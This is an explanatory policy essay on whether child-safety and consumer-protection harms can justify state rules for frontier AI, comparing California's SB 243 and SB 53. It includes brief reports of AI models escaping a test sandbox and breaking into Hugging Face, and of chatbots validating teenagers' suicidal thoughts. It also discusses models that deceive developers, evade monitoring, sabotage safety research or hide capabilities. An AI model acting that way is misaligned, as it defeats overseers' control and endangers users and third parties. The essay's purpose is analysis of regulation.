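# Whether child-safety and consumer-protection arguments can justify rules for frontier AI before harm occurs

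## Two kinds of AI rule and what sets each in motion

American states regulate artificial intelligence through two bodies of law with different origins. The first grew out of injuries to particular people, above all teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. It covers what chatbot companies must disclose, what they must keep away from children and what they must do when a user is in crisis. The second governs companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. It covers how these companies check a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and keep it under control, and it applies before any catastrophe has happened.

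Lawmakers increasingly use the same arguments to regulate chatbots and frontier models. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports many attempts in state legislatures to apply consumer protection law to both chatbots and "rogue AI frontier models." Whether that can work is an open question. A harm-based case for regulation starts from injuries that identifiable people have already suffered. It clearly applies when a child has died, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that has hurt nobody.

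### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. According to the Free Speech Center, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that a chatbot on the app drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. The Dispatch reports that her claims include strict product liability (a maker's responsibility for a defective product even if it took care), negligence, wrongful death, and deceptive and unfair trade practices.

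The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, in part on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on May 21, 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dropped only one claim and accepted that the app could count as a product, because the product-liability claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The ruling did not establish what the chatbot had done. On a motion to dismiss, as The Dispatch explains, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether she could then win. Google and Character.AI agreed on January 7, 2026 to settle Garcia's case before trial on sealed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots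 for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated those thoughts and drew him away from his family. They attribute this to design choices, namely its memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, and its tendency to flatter and agree. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, a point that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* highlights.

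The Raines make seven claims. Four rest on two theories, defective design and failure to warn, each pleaded once as strict liability and once as negligence. The others are a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action, the claim Adam could have brought had he lived. The parents want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to put safeguards in place for minors and other vulnerable users. They also allege that, before Adam's conversations began, OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, in order to release it in May 2024.

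More suits followed on October 14, 2026, when the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. They filed separately but shared counsel, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages across the complaints. The states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

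### The chatbot laws

High-profile incidents put companion chatbots on legislators' agendas, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), and state legislatures held hearings on users who had come to rely on the chatbots. Garcia (2025) objected before the US Senate to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." Republican and Democratic states both passed laws. They could do so because the Trump administration, although it wants one national framework for AI, asked Congress not to preempt (override) state child-safety laws.

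California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, shows the usual pattern. The enacted text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice assistants.

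The duties fall on the operator, the firm that makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is artificial. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor toward sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made.

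SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. A person who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation, meaning a concrete personal harm, can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. An operator owes these duties from the first conversation, but the statute's own remedy is available only after someone has been injured.

Twelve states had passed laws of this type by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists fifteen states, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, because it also covers mental health bots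 and chatbots in general. A later edition of the tracker from the Future of Privacy Forum counts nearly 126 chatbot bills that year, across 37 states.

All twelve companion chatbot laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol. They all apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of whose language model it uses (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Chatbot laws*). A small company that builds a companion app on a model it rents from another firm is responsible for that app, while the firm that trained the model has to comply only if it offers a chatbot of its own.

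Some of these laws require much more than notices and hotlines. Connecticut forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, Tobey and colleagues note, so the test is what the bot could do. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine and which OpenAI supported. It sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, ABC News reported.

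New York followed in October by banning twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, such as suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. Providers must verify users' ages before giving them access and must offer a way to do so without government identification, as LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The state's attorney general can sue violators, and penalties can include shutting the chatbot down.

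### Frontier rules

Unlike the chatbot laws, which followed the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, the frontier rules did not follow harm to any particular person. In the findings that open California's SB 53, the legislature wrote of a "concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. The legislators cited a report that the governor had commissioned and testimony at their own hearings. This is hazard evidence, meaning evidence that a system could cause harm rather than that it has.

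Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins contrasts SB 53, which concentrates on model development, with Colorado's AI Act, which also covers downstream uses of high-risk systems.

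*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties fall on that group.

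The statute is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

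A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The statute lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, applies mitigations based on those assessments, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

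When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of a narrow class of critical safety incidents.

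Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A company can face them for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework, even if no injury occurs. The regime is light in one respect, because the company writes the promises that bind it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, as quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

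### Testing, weight security and control

Capability testing measures whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the danger, runs the model on them and compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. A model that holds back looks safer than it is, so testers may remove the safeguards that ordinary users meet. OpenAI did this in 2026 in an internal test of its models' hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the company switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the open internet was a service that fetched software. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

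What happens after a test depends on the framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework tied extra safeguards to that rating and that the company had released the model without them, in breach of SB 53. OpenAI disputes this. In the model's safety report, as Nolan recounts, the company wrote that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk is combined with an ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said the model had not shown that ability. The company has also said it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on proxy tests.

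Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model works, from theft. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer cannot recall the copy. The precautions resemble those for any very valuable file and include restricting access to a few people, logging who touches the weights, limiting how much data can leave the network, and guarding against insiders as well as outside hackers. SB 53 covers only unreleased weights, since weights the developer has published can no longer be stolen.

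Loss of control means an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's instructions and they cannot promptly stop it. Precautions against it include the sandbox, limits on the accounts and tools a model can use, monitoring, human approval for risky steps, and a reliable way to shut the model down. Some precautions address the model's own tendencies. The safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, are meant to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. Hidden capabilities would also make the capability tests unreliable. Most of this work takes place inside the developer's systems, often before any customer has used the model.

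Injuries to children or consumers might justify one of these measures but not another, so each needs a separate assessment. SB 243 and SB 53 differ in nearly every aspect of their design, although the same legislature passed both and the same governor signed them two weeks apart.

| | Chatbot laws (SB 243) | Frontier rules (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deaths and other injuries linked to chatbots, and the lawsuits over them | Expert reports and testimony that AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe |
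| Regulated object | A service: the companion chatbot that users talk to | A model: anything above 10^26 training operations, including models in internal use |
| Regulated firm | The operator, whatever its size and whoever trained the model | The developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Person protected | The user, with extra protection for known minors | The public at large |
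| Evidence required | A violation and an "injury in fact" to the person suing | A missing or misleading document, an unreported incident or a breach of the firm's own framework; no injury |
| Remedy | Injunction, attorney's fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general only |

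## The view that child and consumer protection cannot support frontier rules

SB 243 and SB 53 have so little in common that a critic might doubt whether the injuries behind the first can justify anything in the second. Set out in steps, the doubt becomes an argument:

1. The reason for a rule limits what the rule can require.
2. Children and consumers come to harm by using a service that a company has released.
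3. The dangers behind frontier rules can arise before release, inside the developer, or through thieves and other third parties.
4. So harm to children and consumers is not a reason for frontier rules.

Premise 1 is about whether a reason fits the rule it is used to support. Suppose a town sets a low speed limit because children cross the road outside a school. That reason supports a limit on that road during school hours, but not on the highway ten miles away. A highway limit may be a good idea, but it needs its own reason. Similarly, someone can accept all four steps and still support SB 53 because of hazard evidence.

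Premise 2 matches the best-known cases. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine each used a released product, and their parents attribute the harm to conversations with it.

Premise 3 is the least disputed. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) defends something close to it. He argues that rules about how people use AI are not enough, because only the developer can take primary responsibility for some precautions, such as research on controlling models and giving the government access to a model for national-security tests before release. He would regulate frontier companies as a whole, including the models they keep for themselves. Unlike SB 53, his framework would have private bodies certify companies that volunteer, and those companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

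### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software. Only the company's own engineers in California use the model, to write code and run experiments. No customer has access, and the company offers nothing to minors.

The company has no duties under SB 243 because it makes no companion chatbot platform available to users and so is not an operator. Its engineers talk to the model, but the statute's definition, in the text from LegiScan, excludes bots that a business uses only for its own operations, internal research or technical assistance. The company therefore doesn't have to write a suicide protocol, send break reminders or file a yearly report, and nobody can sue it for a violation. The other states' chatbot laws lead to the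 same result because they too apply to whoever offers a chatbot to the public. Connecticut's law includes a test of what a bot could do, but it restricts only what a company offers to minors.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a model of this size. The company must produce the framework and send regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services even if it never releases the model. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally.

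The company must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement is narrower than the statute's purpose might suggest, because theft of the weights or loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

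Publishing risk summaries is a large duty, but it doesn't apply until the company deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment. Since the state also keeps the internal-use summaries confidential, the public could read the company's framework and never learn that this particular model exists.

The two laws do divide the subject as the argument predicts, but that shows only what legislators wrote, and the argument is about what they could justify. They could have written a child-safety law that covered internal models, though it is hard to see how harm to children would have been a good reason for it. A child might die when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, but so might an adult patient, and neither need ever have used an AI product. A rule to prevent such attacks would protect children only in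 the way flood control does, as members of the general public.

### Who holds which premise

The writers who come closest to this view each hold only part of it. The best-known case against narrow child-safety laws is *AI & Child Safety* by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics. He wrote it in response to the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and OpenAI's promise of age detection and parental controls, and he makes three complaints.

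The first argument is that age gates do not work. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or wear their parents down. Others move to worse services, as Leicht believes happened with pornography after Louisiana restricted access to it. Downloads of VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose sharply when Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, and Leicht sees substantial evidence that minors drove much of the increase. A gate strict enough to stop all this would intrude badly on everyone's privacy.

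Leicht also expects such rules to shift blame. Once a company has the required age check, it can respond to any new tragedy by blaming the child who got around it, the parents or the school. Finally, he argues that political attention is scarce, and that legislators who pass a narrow law will feel they have dealt with AI and miss the chance to pass something broader.

The evidence on age gates is too thin to support his conclusion that they "really work nowhere." Rising VPN downloads show that some people get around the gates, but not how many children are stopped by them. Ball shares the worry about evasion. In *On AI and Children*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts that child-safety laws will push minors toward models with freely available weights on foreign websites. He still favors age checks, content limits and parental controls, and treats the evasion as a drawback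 to weigh.

The claim about companies has better support. Leicht predicted that AI developers would back narrow child-safety rules, and some did. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined chatbot bills introduced in early 2026 in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All resembled a recent Oregon law but were easier on companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots within another service, an exemption that could cover Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive allowed only the state attorney general to enforce them. Hawaii's bill required disclosures only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

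Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. The shared wording points to some coordination, but Transformer did not establish who wrote it. Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, had seen no model bill but described Google as "consistent on what they want to see." Colorado's governor signed the state's bill in May 2026. Murray reports in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final version was too weak.

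This fits Leicht's suspicion that companies like narrow rules because such rules limit their exposure, but it does not prove that motive. As a counterexample, OpenAI supported California's SB 1119 even though the bill includes risk assessments and audits.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that most regulation driven by public anger over children or jobs "really does not help frontier risk." This is the closest Leicht comes to claiming that child safety *cannot* justify frontier rules, but it is a political forecast. A child-safety group has no reason to fight for a clause on catastrophic risk when a simpler bill would give it what it wants, and negotiators will cut that clause first if the bill runs into trouble. The record of the 2026 bills would show whether this has happened.

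Leicht's advice to advocates suggests that he leans toward thinking child-safety arguments can, in principle, justify frontier rules. He regards the suicides as an early sign of a general problem: capable chatbots can influence the people who rely on them. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) urges advocates to oppose age gates and use the child-safety debate to win tests for deception and sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user.

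In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, said he was glad to see policymakers take child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways." Such laws could pull companies in different directions and still leave gaps. For instance, a ban on emotionally engaging chatbots for children does little for adults. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Beyond safety* similarly argues that treating online manipulation mainly as a child-safety issue misdiagnoses the problem, because adults fall for it too.

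Brundage accepts that a law written for one risk tends to cover only that risk, a practical point related to premise 1. To address this, he would have the federal government require transparency and audits of frontier companies' safety practices, and handle the risks to children within that framework. The case for the framework would then rest on the whole range of risks and would not depend on injuries to children.

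In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google treats child protection and frontier AI separately. It asks for federal rules on chatbots and minors, including disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a protocol for questions about self-harm. For frontier models, it wants a separate regulator that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise, with audits before release. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that this leaves most everyday AI to laws that require a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, when much of the harm builds up gradually and no single party is responsible for it. Still, Google's plan shows that a company can accept rules on both subjects while thinking they need different ones.

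The bluntest statement of premise 1 comes from opponents of regulation. *On AI and Children* mentions people who use child safety as a "useful entry point" for a wider fight against AI. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a partisan attack on the groups behind the Utah bill HB 286, objects that the bill covered only companies with over $500 million in revenue and models above a computing threshold: "That is not a child safety statute." Most of the article is about who paid for the campaign, which doesn't affect whether the bill was justified. But the point about scope is fair, because a small company's chatbot can hurt a child as badly as a large one's.

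### Laws with more than one purpose

Premise 1 is simplest to apply when each rule has a single reason, but legislatures rarely write rules for only one reason. SB 53's findings are mostly about catastrophe, but the bill was also meant to "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices." HB 286 would have required large developers to publish plans for child-safety risks alongside plans for catastrophic ones, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

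American courts do not require a law to have a single purpose either. When they review ordinary economic regulation, they ask whether any legitimate purpose could support it, including one that no legislator mentioned. They often require a closer fit between the law and its purpose when a law restricts speech, and Ball expects some chatbot laws to fail for that reason. This requirement may therefore be a greater legal obstacle for the chatbot rules than for the frontier rules, although a developer could also challenge the frontier rules' mandatory disclosures as compelled speech.

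Putting two purposes in one statute does not mean that evidence for one supports the other. The Dossier reports that parents testified in Utah about chatbots that had groomed and psychologically damaged their children. That testimony was a reason to make developers publish child-safety plans, but it gave legislators no information about whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. They needed other evidence for that half of the bill.

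The objection does succeed for duties that serve both purposes. A whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a danger to children as well as one who reports a stolen model. An outside auditor who already has access to a company's records can check its plans for both child safety and catastrophic risk. If a state has set up audits to protect children, adding a check on catastrophic risk costs less than creating a new audit system, so a weaker case can justify it.

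Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. Every duty needs at least one reason that fits it, but it can have several, and they can add up.

### Harm that starts before release

The problem with premise 2 is that the same model can underlie both the chatbot and the dangerous capability. If the Raines are right that OpenAI cut its safety testing short, Adam was harmed while talking with the chatbot, but the best chance to prevent that harm came months earlier, inside the company. A rule has to apply when someone can still prevent the injury, which may be long before it occurs.

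Some of Ball's own examples also connect consumer protection and child safety to frontier rules. To show why policing users is not enough, he imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might owe nothing. Most fraud victims are consumers, so this is a consumer-protection argument for duties on developers. In *On AI and Children*, he points out that teenagers will soon have coding agents able to break into a school's network or a classmate's smart home. Testing models for hacking ability would then matter to child safety too, because the attacker could be a child.

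The clearest counterexample is AI-generated sexual abuse material, where the child may never have used an AI service. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported being victims of deepfake nude images. The national hotline received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025. Offenders adapt openly available models on their own computers, where no provider can filter the output.

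Kale and colleagues trace part of the danger to training. Some popular models were trained on datasets that contained abuse images. Removing those images may not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. The researchers showed this with harmless material. They trained image models on pictures of blond people without glasses and pictures of people in glasses who weren't blond, and the models could then produce blond people in glasses. Developers who want to protect children therefore have to consider, before anyone uses a model, what it could do.

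British law already follows this logic. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new statute, describes an offence that covers AI models optimised to create abuse images, whatever service the model is part of. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes ministers' plan to let AI developers and child-protection charities test models for this ability. The testing would take place before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The plan permits these tests but does not require them. Testers need permission because generating such images is normally a crime, even for a researcher. Kale and colleagues found the same obstacle in the United States, where developers either test harmless stand-ins or skip the tests.

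Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim. Harm to children can begin in the training data, in the model or with a stranger who has adapted it. But different dangers can arise at the same stage of development. An image model that can run on a home computer may be very dangerous to children and still fall far below SB 53's threshold, while a frontier model may be excellent at hacking but harmless as a homework tutor. The corrected premises therefore leave open, for each precaution, whether it would prevent the kind of injury that children or consumers have suffered.

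### Testing, weight security and control

Whether these harms justify capability testing depends on what the test measures. Abuse images are a good reason to test, before release, whether a model can make them, and the suicides are a good reason to test how a chatbot responds to a desperate teenager over weeks of conversation. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wants safety tests before children use any AI product. But none of these injuries bears on whether a model can help design a pathogen, and testing for that requires different tasks, different experts and a different threshold.

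Even an audit can fall well short of a capability test. An earlier version of SB 243 required regular independent audits, but a California State Assembly analysis shows that the auditor would have checked only whether the operator complied with the bill. Legislators later replaced the audits with self-reporting, according to another California Legislature analysis.

Child-safety and consumer-protection arguments give the least support to rules on securing model weights. Hackers who steal customer records take something from the customers, but hackers who copy a model's weights harm nobody outside the developer until someone uses the copy. A thief could use it to exploit children, but offenders can already do that with free models, so securing one more model would protect few children. The case for guarding frontier weights rests instead on capabilities that free models lack, such as carrying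 out a serious cyberattack.

Child and consumer protection support some control precautions better than others. Leicht's proposal has force for precautions that address a model's own tendencies. A chatbot that deceives a lonely teenager and a model that deceives its developer may share a flaw, and a test for deception could catch both. How often the flaw is the same is an empirical question. A model can flatter users without ever trying to escape monitoring, so a legislature should not treat a good score on one as strong evidence about the other. Other precautions, such as the sandbox, restrict what a model can reach, whatever its tendencies. If only engineers use a model, protecting children or customers gives no reason to require these precautions, so the objection holds there, at least until such a model escapes and injures someone else, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging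 Face.

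## The view that only demonstrated harm justifies regulation

Some opponents of frontier rules think lawmakers should wait until someone has been harmed, whether a child, a customer or a company like Hugging Face. The chatbot laws may meet this standard because they respond to actual deaths, but SB 53 does not, since it is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

People who favor waiting argue that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and that estimates by people who study the subject differ by orders of magnitude. A legislature that acts before harm occurs has to guess which precautions would help. If it guesses wrong, companies may spend years on useless precautions, which large companies can afford more easily than the start-ups competing with them. Once a harm has happened, investigators can count the victims, look for the cause and later check whether a rule reduced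 the number of new cases. On this view, legislators should therefore act on known harms and otherwise rely on existing law, including lawsuits by people who get hurt.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53. The Hill reports that developers would have had to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that they would have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the bill's threshold as $100 million in cost and 10^26 training operations. SB 53 later adopted the same computing threshold.

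Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill that September. He objected to a threshold based on size, because small specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how a model was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wrote that a California law on the subject "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that line as an example of a wider call for "evidence-based" AI rules. It also cites an open letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models lead to mass casualties.

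Newsom's position was milder than the letter's. In the same message he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He thought an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where their abilities are heading, was missing. Such a study can be done before anyone is hurt. Newsom asked three experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California develop a better approach, and he signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto.

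### Casado's test of marginal risk

Martin Casado comes closer to the pure view. He is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm whose investments AI rules could affect. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) welcomed the veto and proposed that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk," meaning a new class of risk that a technology introduces and that existing policy cannot handle. He gives internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, as a past example. Until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI, he would leave it under the rules that already govern computer systems.

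Casado supports this with two warnings that he thinks proved wrong. Many people considered OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years with, in his judgment, minimal effect on security threats. Commentators also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but Casado had not seen a meaningful example. These cases show that some warnings are wrong but not how often, because Casado chose them after the fact and did not look for warnings that had come true.

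His test is also easier to meet than it first appears. A controlled study could show that a model helps novices do something dangerous that a search engine would not help them do, before any novice had done it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same comparison with earlier technologies. Newsom commissioned the report after the veto, and much of the thinking behind SB 53 came from it. Someone can therefore accept marginal risk as the test and still favor rules that apply before harm occurs.

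Others at a16z have gone further. In a conversation between Casado and two of the firm's policy staff, which StationLM transcribed, one speaker says regulation can come only once the risks "emerge and are known."

### Acting on an unknown probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument from uncertainty in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They say a probability can be based on past events, as when a car insurer counts accidents, or on a precise model, as when a poker player calculates the odds from the rules of the game. They see neither basis for an AI catastrophe, so they regard published estimates of its probability as personal judgments.

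"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle whether it is. The paper compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

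Whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test can depend on the estimated probability of catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, *r* the share of that probability the rule removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose the loss would be $1 trillion and the rule would halve the risk. If *p* is 1 percent, the rule is worth up to $5 billion. If *p* is 0.01 percent, it is worth only $50 million. A rule that costs $500 million passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, and a legislature has no good way to choose between them.

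A rule that costs $10 million passes on both, so uncertainty about *p* is a serious objection only to expensive rules. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because the costs and benefits are uncertain too, but they reach a similar conclusion. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Their examples include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reports of adverse events, whistleblower protections and early-warning systems, all of which can begin before a catastrophe.

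These policies belong to a strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. In phishing, for example, an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. The model that writes the email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses in email filters, browsers and staff training, which also work against human fraudsters. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which uses licenses, export controls or bans on freely available weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They expect such limits to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and they worry that a society relying on the limits would be badly prepared when that happened.

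They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a license to build a model restricts freedom in this way, and even a favorable cost-benefit analysis would not remove the objection. The objection does not apply to spending public money on better hospital networks.

Their later essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Berkman Klein Center featured in May 2026, argues that a government needs a stronger justification for a measure that anticipates harm, restricts someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They still leave room for precaution. They rank voluntary evaluations before release as relatively mild and think that, done well, these could give defenders more time to prepare. By their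 criteria, SB 53 needs more justification than a law against fraud, because it anticipates harm and places some of its burden on developers whose models other people might misuse. But it went through a legislature and bans nothing outright.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Casado that catastrophe forecasts are weak, but they would start regulating sooner. They disagree with most supporters of frontier rules mainly about licenses and restrictions on release, and much less about disclosure.

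Bommasani and colleagues challenge the assumption that only observed harm counts as evidence. They also accept scientific prediction, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and comparison with historical cases as evidence. For example, they argue that people can know a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because physicists could predict the explosion from a precise theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no such theory. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe current methods of evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc." Still, they need only show that evidence can exist before an injury. A crash test would have shown this just as well, since engineers can use one to find out, before any driver is burned, that a car's fuel tank ruptures.

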